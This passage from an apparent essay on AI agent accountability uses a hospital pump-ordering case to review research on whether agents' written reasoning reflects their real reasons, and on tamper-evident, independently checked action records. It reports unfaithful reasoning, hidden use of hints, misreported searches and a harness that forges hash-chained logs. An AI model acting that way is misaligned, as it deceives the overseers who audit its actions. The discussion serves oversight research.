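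The history still matters in ordinary use, because the agent reads it before writing its reasoning. But in this experiment the history affected the move almost entirely through what the agent wrote. If the purchasing agent works the same way, B's place on the list could have influenced what the agent wrote at 09:13, but would have had little further influence on what the agent did at 09:14.

A frontier agent may not work the same way. When the researchers had the file's lock switched once before the decision, swapping the text still redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely moved the file with either text. Both models are small, and larger ones can do more without writing out their reasoning. Dhoot and Hao found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could multiply numbers of several digits without a chain of thought, while most of the other models they tested needed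 one. A frontier agent might compare two delivery dates without writing anything, and then its action would depend less on the text.

Changing the text can also exaggerate how much the model relied on it. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B puzzles that chain together facts about made-up words. When they changed one step in the model's written reasoning and let it continue, it reached the answer implied by the changed step 88.2% of the time. In a stricter test, they left the words alone and replaced the model's internal activity at that step with activity from a run in which the step was different. The answer then changed as predicted 76.9% of the time. The gap between the two tests was widest on the easiest puzzles, at 20 percentage points. They suggest that a model which sees an altered step may be rereading text that has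 become inconsistent, so hospitals should treat results from text editing as upper limits on that reliance.

### Following the plan without following the reason

Another result from the file-moving study makes things harder for the ward. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the statements about locks in finished reasoning, the agent's move changed in just one pair. The agent seems to have followed the plan in the text, something like "so I should move this file", rather than the fact that was supposed to support it.

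An agent could therefore act on the passage from 09:13 without acting on the reason in it, since it might be responding only to the last sentence, "Cancel 318 and order from B". *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) raises a similar worry about agents that navigate from visual input, which might just copy words like "turn right" from their reasoning. It addresses this by keeping the reasoning plausible and reversing only the direction it recommends. This is a better test of whether the agent follows an argument to its conclusion than inserting a stock text. But because the test changes the conclusion, it can't show that the considerations leading up to it influenced the agent.

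The better way to test a reason is to change it, delete everything after it, and let the agent write its own conclusion. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane edited their texts this way, which may be why changing a single step had a much larger effect in their study. In the pump case, an engineer could change "A can't until Friday" to "A can too", delete the rest of the passage, and see whether the agent still cancels A's order.

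An agent's conclusion may also fail to follow from its own reasons. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and label each part of their reasoning. They nearly always made the move they announced, with mismatch rates of 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. (When Wang used software to guess the announced move from free text, Haiku's rate appeared to be 26.4%, mostly because the software picked out moves that the model had mentioned and rejected.) But the announced move often broke a rule the model had just written down. In one hand, Haiku estimated its chance of winning at 42%, when it needed only 16.7% to break even. It restated the rule that it should raise when the margin was more than five points, then called, citing the hand's "marginal strength".

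Haiku misapplied its own rule in 218 decisions, and in 99.5% of them it erred on the side of caution. Bad arithmetic would have produced mistakes in both directions. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut these errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. So a general caution decided these hands, not the rule Haiku wrote down, and that caution showed only in phrases like "marginal strength". A ward that found "choose the cheapest supplier that can deliver in time" in the agent's reasoning should check that the agent's choice fits the rule before accepting the rule as the reason.

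### Knowing about the wall and walking into it

An agent may hold a true belief and be able to report it without that belief influencing what it does. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as it moved around a grid to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three cases the paper describes, the agent chose a direction that was blocked by a wall, even though it correctly reported that the wall was there when asked separately.

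To measure such failures, they estimated from the model's internal activity where it took itself to be and whether it had the key. They also inferred from its past moves how much it valued each position. The belief–action gap is the value it gave up by making the move it made:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

Here $\hat q$ is the agent's estimated belief about its current state $s$, $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, and $g$ is the value the agent puts on that state. If the agent values going right at 2.0 and going up at 1.5, and it goes up, the gap is 0.5. A gap of zero means the agent did the best thing it could, given its beliefs and preferences.

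Over 3,194 moves, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to choose before reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Reasoning thus seems to bring an agent's actions closer to its beliefs, though a gap remains. Part of the gap in both conditions may be error, because the figures depend on rough estimates of the model's values. In new situations, those estimates predicted only 45.2% of its moves after reasoning and 29.2% before, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

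The researchers also interrupted the model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose. Its choice typically settled about halfway through the text. When it announced a decision, its choice had nearly always settled earlier, typically about 500 tokens before the announcement. This suggests that much of what an agent writes comes too late to have produced its choice. If the purchasing agent had settled on B before it mentioned delivery dates, it might have added the dates as a justification.

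But reasoning that comes after a choice has settled can still overturn it. When the researchers added a sentence endorsing the model's second choice, the model usually switched to it. It did so in 62.5% of cases even when it had been at least 95% sure of its first choice. Similarly, someone who provisionally chooses a supplier and then checks the delivery dates can fairly give the dates as part of her reason for going ahead. They didn't suggest the supplier, but she would have changed her mind if they had been bad.

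### The shopper's list and the detective's

An example in Anscombe's *Intention* helps explain what these experiments test. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical, but the man's list guides the shopping and the detective's describes it. So if the man buys margarine instead of the butter on his list, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the detective's list.

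An agent's chain of thought could be like either list. Researchers test this by swapping the reasoning, which is like giving the shopper a different list to see whether he buys different things. In the file-moving study, the agent usually acted differently when its reasoning was swapped.

A shopping list doesn't explain why its owner wants butter, though, and carrying out a written plan doesn't show why the agent chose it. The passage from 09:13 plausibly states the agent's motivating reason if the agent's choice depends on the delivery dates in it. If an engineer changes the dates and the agent keeps A's order, then B's earlier delivery was a reason the agent acted on, and it can give the ward that reason. It may have had other reasons that it left out, so the ward should still ask about price and the recall.

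If the agent would cancel A's order whatever the dates were, the passage is at best a justification. It may be a good one, since a ward with two days' stock has reason to prefer the supplier that can deliver tomorrow. But the agent would have had that reason without acting on it, in Davidson's sense, even though it wrote it down beforehand. If it then told the ward that it switched because B was faster, it would be defending the order but not the judgement that led to it.

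### What a comparison with diaries excuses

People's notes are open to the same doubt. A ward manager might write in her diary, and believe, that she turned down a job applicant for lack of experience, when the real reason was the applicant's accent. If Haidt is right, she may have come up with the reason she recorded after deciding, and writing it down the same evening doesn't make it more accurate.

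Vispute and Kadam defend agents' records with a similar comparison: hospitals and courts rely on doctors' case notes and judges' written opinions for audits, even though these are also self-reported. This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject an agent's reasoning just because the agent wrote it. If the manager can answer for her decision by reading from her diary, an agent shouldn't need a perfect record to answer for its own.

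The agent's text is better evidence than a diary in one respect. The manager wrote her entry after she had decided, while the agent wrote its passage before it acted, so the passage could have affected what it did. Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that reasoning written before an answer improved a judge's predictions of a model's other answers by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 3 to 4 for explanations written afterwards. The advantage may depend on the task, since their separate study, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that the two kinds of explanation helped model judges about equally.

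The hospital should still test the passage, despite the comparison. An engineer can rerun the agent's morning with different delivery dates as many times as she likes, whereas nobody can rerun the manager's decision with a different accent. A hospital that could run this test and chose not to would have less excuse for trusting the text than someone who trusts a diary.

Readers of diaries also know a good deal about how people deceive themselves. They expect a manager to make herself look fair, and they can ask her about the applicant and watch her reconsider. They have no such experience with agents, whose habits differ sharply between models. GPT-5.5 followed simple hints without mentioning them far more often than most of the other models did, so a hospital that learned to trust one model's reasoning would have to start again when it switched to another. The agent also can't look back,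 as the manager can, and say that the entry leaves something out. But if the engineer has run the test, the agent can tell the ward more than the manager could: "I wrote that B would deliver sooner, and when the engineer changed that line, I kept A's order in 17 runs out of 20."

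## What a record must contain to support giving reasons

The purchasing agent can quote its reasoning from 09:13 only if somebody arranged to keep it. The hospital therefore has to decide, before anything goes wrong, what the agent and the ordering software should write down.

*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) addresses a similar problem in institutions, which often keep the evidence for a decision and the decision's outcome but not the step between them. Brandes justifies each entry in a record with a removal test, which leaves the entry out of an otherwise complete record and checks what a reader can no longer do. The same test works for an agent that has to answer for an act.

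### What an answering agent has to do

An agent that answers fully has five tasks. The table lists the entries each task needs and the philosophers whose accounts call for them.

| Task | Entries needed | Called for by |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the act as the agent understood it | The task, the exact order it meant to change, and what it had read | Anscombe, O'Brien |
| State its motivating reason | The consideration it acted on, written before the act | Scanlon, Smith |
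| Say why the other options lost | Each option it considered, what counted against it, and the standard of comparison | Shoemaker |
| Defend the reason under questioning | The evidence, how sure the agent was, and what would have changed its decision | Scanlon, O'Brien, Marchettoni |
| Disavow the reason if it fails | A later entry naming the judgement it withdraws | Smith, Hubbs |

With the list of what it had read, the agent can say whether it had any warning that B might not deliver.

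The standard of comparison is easy to overlook because a list of pros and cons looks complete without it. Suppose supplier A charges £900 a pump and delivers on Friday, while supplier B charges £1,000 and delivers tomorrow. A buyer who puts speed first will choose B, and one who won't pay more than £950 will choose A, but both could list the same pros and cons. The agent needs the standard as well as the list to answer Shoemaker's question of why one option beat another.

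When an agent disavows a reason, it should add a new entry and leave the old one unchanged. If it rewrote the reason from 09:13, it couldn't see in later sessions which judgement had failed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) also treats corrections as new records that refer to the original.

Some views require less of the record. O'Brien's basic answerability needs only the task and the steps, and on Hubbs's account an agent can disavow an act using only an action log. If Sparrow and Flenady are right that only people can answer, the hospital manager would need the same entries and a note of who authorised the agent to act.

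### The Agent Execution Record

Vispute and Kadam's version of a reasons record, the Agent Execution Record, includes many of these entries. In their example of failed database connections, the agent first looks up the database's network address. The record for this step has fields for the intent (to rule out a network fault), the observation (the address is fine) and the inference (the agent should check the listeners next). An intent like this gives the aim of a step and often the reason for it.

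The record also keeps every version of the agent's plan. When the agent finds that one listener is down, it writes a second plan, marks the first as superseded and identifies the step that made it change the plan. These versions would help the ward find out whether the agent aimed to get rid of A's pumps or to get pumps sooner, and so whether cancelling first made sense.

At the end, the agent writes a verdict (in the example, that one machine ran out of memory), a confidence score and a list of the steps that support the verdict. Developers can compare the scores with experts' later judgements to see whether the agent is right more often when it is more confident. Other fields trace the agent's authority back through the on-call team to the automatic alert that started the investigation, and list the documents that actually entered its context. A list of everything it could have searched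 would be less useful, since the ward wants to know whether the agent had read the recall notice.

Developers already keep two other kinds of record. A checkpoint saves the message history and tool results after each step, so that an interrupted agent can resume. A trace logs every tool call and every exchange with the model, with times and costs. Either may contain the agent's reason, but a record with separate fields prompts the agent to state a reason it might otherwise leave out. Such a record also takes less space. For an invented ten-step investigation, Vispute and Kadam estimate that their record would take 25 to 130 kilobytes, compared with about 560 kilobytes for checkpoints, each of which repeats everything before it. But a hospital that wants to replay the agent's decision still needs the full transcript.

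The record's biggest gap is in what it keeps about alternatives. The verdict has a field for rejected alternatives, but these are rival explanations of the fault, such as a wrongly configured address, which evidence can show to be false. Supplier C is different because it was a possible choice that the agent passed over, not a claim that evidence could disprove. The intent field doesn't help either, because it records what a step is for, not why the agent chose that step over another with the same aim. The record also has no field for the standard by which an agent ranks its options, or for disavowing a reason later.

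Other designs cover some of this. The *Five-Plane Reference Architecture* records which clauses of a written policy produced each decision, so it supplies the standard when written rules settle the matter. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a record with fields for a claim, the evidence, the warrant that connects them, possible defeaters and missing evidence. In the pump case, the warrant might be that a supplier who can deliver before the stock runs out is preferable to a cheaper one. A defeater would be that B has no pumps to send, and the missing evidence would be confirmation from B that it has some.

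Chang and Chang also require a record with a verdict before the system can make any lasting change. They illustrate the rule with a flood rescue in which a model confidently predicts that a route will work, although its own scores show little basis for this. The system holds the plan back, sends a drone to look, adds a revised claim to the record and approves a different route. They haven't yet tested the design in practice. Under the same rule, before cancelling order 318, the purchasing agent would have had to note that nobody had confirmed B's stock.

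### Writing the reason in time and keeping it unchanged

A reason written on the day of the complaint may be accurate, but readers can't tell it from a rationalisation. Brandes points to a rule in American administrative law that courts judge a government agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but not add new ones. By the same rule, the purchasing agent could explain four days later how it had understood B's promise but couldn't offer the recall as its reason instead.

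The time on an entry is only as reliable as the software that wrote it. Brandes's automatic check flags records made more than 24 hours after a decision. That window is far too long for an agent that acts within a minute. The hospital could instead have its ordering system block any cancellation until it receives a reason.

The record also has to stop anyone from changing an entry later. A common method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. In a hash chain, each entry contains the fingerprint of the one before it, so anyone who alters the entry for 09:13 has to alter every later entry too. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed tampering with the last entry, because no later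 entry contained that entry's fingerprint, but fingerprints of whole batches of events exposed it.

An operator could still keep two complete versions of a log and show each to different auditors. In tests, publishing the batch fingerprints on a public blockchain exposed every such case, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events.

The flight recorder has a field called "intent", but it holds only the tool and inputs the model proposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the model's reasoning because it varies between models, it may contain private information, and the provider may forbid customers to log it. So the flight recorder could protect every entry about order 318, and the ward still couldn't learn from those entries why the agent cancelled it. The hospital would have to record the reasons itself and protect them in the same way.

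The law probably won't make the hospital do so either. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the type of system. But Zhao (2026) notes in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the article doesn't specify which records would settle any particular claim about an agent.

### Why one writer isn't enough

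A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding harness write false records and protect them with its own hash chain. The harness left out something the model had written in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in another 14, and all 28 records passed the chain's verification.

Records can also lose material by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of the 28 records in one set of runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Any reasoning in a rejected reply would also be missing.

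Dai and colleagues found these gaps by keeping a second record, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model. Comparing the two records exposed 64 of the 66 alterations they had made and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

Zhao proves that a log written only by the party under audit can't establish that it is complete. The purchasing agent's software could write the same log whether it recorded everything it did or also cancelled an order and left that out. An auditor who sees only the log can't tell which happened. The hospital therefore needs entries from a source the agent doesn't control, such as the ordering system or the supplier's confirmations.

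### What the fidelity score checks

In Vispute and Kadam's design, the agent keeps its own record, and three other programs keep logs that it can read but can't alter. One copies every message between the agent and its tools, another logs each typed command before it runs, and the third notes every file that the agent creates, changes or deletes. After the session, a separate program compares these logs with the agent's record and scores that record's fidelity between 0 and 1.

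The score reflects how many of its real tool calls the agent recorded, how often it named the right tool, how many calls it invented and how many it hid. The program also compares inputs. The paper describes an error from its authors' own deployment, in which an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its request had named Ashburn. The paper gives no formula for combining these measures into one number.

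Suppose the purchasing agent made five tool calls and recorded all of them correctly. It would get a perfect score whether it said it chose B because B promises delivery tomorrow or because B is cheaper, since it would have made the same five calls either way. The score measures whether the log matches what the agent did, but an agent can produce the same log for different reasons.

Still, the independent logs can show that some stated reasons are false. If the agent wrote that it had compared the delivery dates of A and B, but the logs show that it never opened anything from A, it can't have made that comparison. Vispute and Kadam plan a similar test of whether agents that say they will rule out a fault go on to look for it. A reason that passes such a test is consistent with what the agent did, but other reasons may be too. To choose between them, an engineer has to change the stated reason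 and see whether the agent acts differently.

### Linking reasons to evidence

An agent can better defend its reasons when the record links each claim to the document behind it, but only if somebody follows the links. In Vispute and Kadam's example, the agent rules out a break in the network, giving the reason "all nodes reachable" and citing its first step as proof. But that step was only an address lookup, which showed that the database's name led to three addresses and didn't show that the machines behind them were responding.

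The record should also mark who wrote each piece of evidence. "B can deliver tomorrow" is weaker evidence in the agent's notes than in B's offer, and readers are bad at distinguishing the two. When Dai and colleagues asked language models to judge agents' records and label their evidence, the models overstated the share that rested on more than the agent's own word by 18 to 55 percentage points. Vineis and colleagues address this by separating what an agent states from what its tools return in their explanations of traces.

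Links also help agents use their own notes. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, gave an agent short lessons from past tasks, each linked to a summary and a full record of the run it came from. Some of the lessons were wrong, because the software that wrote them had to guess why a run had succeeded or failed. Across eight sets of tasks, the agent's average score was 90.2 with the links, 87.0 with the same lessons but no links, and 79.5 with no memory. On tasks it could normally solve without memory, it failed 6.5% of the time with the lessons alone and 4.5% with the links.

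The agent with links was also instructed to look up doubtful lessons, so the links may not account for all of the improvement. The scores also measure success at tasks, not the quality of reasons. But they suggest that an agent is less likely to be misled by an old note if it can check the note against its source.

The agent also has to find the right entries among thousands. Duan (2026), in *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, compared splitting an agent's history into equal lengths with splitting it into units built from the inputs and outputs of its tool calls. The tool-call units raised the share of searches that returned all the evidence within a fixed amount of text by 19 percentage points. If the hospital's software split its log at arbitrary points, a search for order 318 might return the cancellation without the reason for it.

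### The pump log rewritten

Here is the morning of the switch again, in a record that meets the specification.

| Time | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | Agent | Task: get infusion pumps to the ward before its stock runs out. Order 318 with A is open. |
| 09:12 | Ordering system | Opened: stock list, order 318, B's offer. Not opened: C's offer, recall notice for A's pumps. |
| 09:13 | Agent | Options: keep order 318, or cancel it and buy from B. Standard: delivery before the stock runs out, then price. |
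| 09:13 | Agent | Reason: B promises delivery tomorrow, A can't deliver until Friday, and the ward has two days' stock. Links: B's offer, order 318, stock list. |
| 09:13 | Agent | Fairly sure. Nobody has confirmed B's date. Would keep order 318 if A could deliver within two days. |
| 09:14 | Ordering system | Cancelled order 318 (A). |
| 09:15 | Ordering system | Placed order 319 (B). |

The ward can now put its questions to both records.

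| The ward's question | Old log | New record |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent mean order 318, or was it a slip for 381? | Unknown | It meant 318, which it named beforehand |
| Why did it switch to B? | Unknown | It wrote that A would deliver too late and B in time |
| Why not C? | Unknown | It never opened C's offer |
| Did it know about the recall? | Unknown | It hadn't opened the notice |
| Would it have stayed with A for a lower price? | Unknown | Not by its own standard, which put delivery first |
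| Why did it cancel before ordering? | Unknown | Unknown |

The answer about the recall is reliable only to the extent that the ordering system tracks what the agent did. If the agent could also read email, it might have learned of the recall there, so the record would need a list from the email system too. The answer about C is the most useful to an engineer because it shows that the agent stopped looking after one acceptable offer.

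The agent still has to present its reason as something it wrote, not something it remembers. But it also wrote that it would have kept A's order if A could have delivered within two days, and an engineer can test that prediction.

With the new record, the agent can also disavow a particular judgement. It can tell the ward that it still thinks delivery should come before price, but that it was wrong to cancel an order because of an unconfirmed promise. It then adds an entry recording this, with a link to the reason from 09:13. Future sessions have to load that entry before they buy anything, or the agent will repeat the mistake. *From Agent Traces to Trust (2026)*, a survey, recommends also tracking what each stored item later influences. The hospital could then look for other open orders that relied on an unconfirmed date from B.

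### Objections to keeping such a record

An agent might write reasons to look good, as people do. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who work with algorithmic systems, and 23 said that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping. One described colleagues who changed data in bulk to meet their targets and changed it back after the audit. A hash chain would expose those edits, but not whether the agent wrote its 09:13 reason to look good. Writing the reason before the act helps a little, because the agent doesn't yet know what it will have to excuse. The hospital can do more by asking for statements that a test could prove false, such as the terms on which the agent would have stayed with A. It should also avoid training the agent on how good its reasons sound. The survey offers some encouragement, since 50 of the 58 people who said that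 record-keeping had changed their organisation thought the change was for the better.

People can also fill in a form without giving a real answer. Brandes examined 25 published statements that online platforms wrote to explain why they had restricted content or accounts. The form has a field for why the item broke the rule, but 18 of the statements never explained this anywhere. In one, the required field for the facts contained only "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is small, and a language model did the first round of grading. Software can detect blank fields and, by comparing many records, stock phrases, but someone has to read an entry to know whether it answers the question.

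Another objection is that agents do many things for no reason they could write down. Smith thinks people often treat something as a reason without noticing, and an agent can't record what it doesn't notice. The new pump record doesn't include why the agent cancelled before ordering, perhaps because the agent never considered the order of the two steps. If the form required a reason for every step, the agent would probably invent one. It is better to let the agent write "no reason considered", and to treat a missing entry as Zhao treats missing evidence, as leaving the question undecided. Many steps, such as opening the stock list, need no reason anyway. Brandes thinks an ordinary event log is enough where everything was already settled. But an agent may overlook a choice that matters, so the hospital should list the acts that always need a reason, starting with cancelling a clinical order.

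Protecting the record takes little computing time and storing it takes little space, which answers the last objection. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that a hash-chained log took 93 times as long to write as a plain list, but still handled about 44,600 events a second on one processor core. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, measured a typical delay of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action, and could prove that an entry belonged to a log of 10,000 with 448 bytes of data. At Vispute and Kadam's upper estimate of 130 kilobytes per case, records of 2,000 orders would take 260 megabytes.

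Privacy and staff time are bigger concerns. A record that explains purchases for a ward may contain details about patients, so the hospital has to control who reads it. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor can open three events out of a thousand without seeing the rest. Staff also have to check the links and run the tests, and they can't do this for every purchase. The hospital could keep full records for clinical orders and a plain action log for paper towels.
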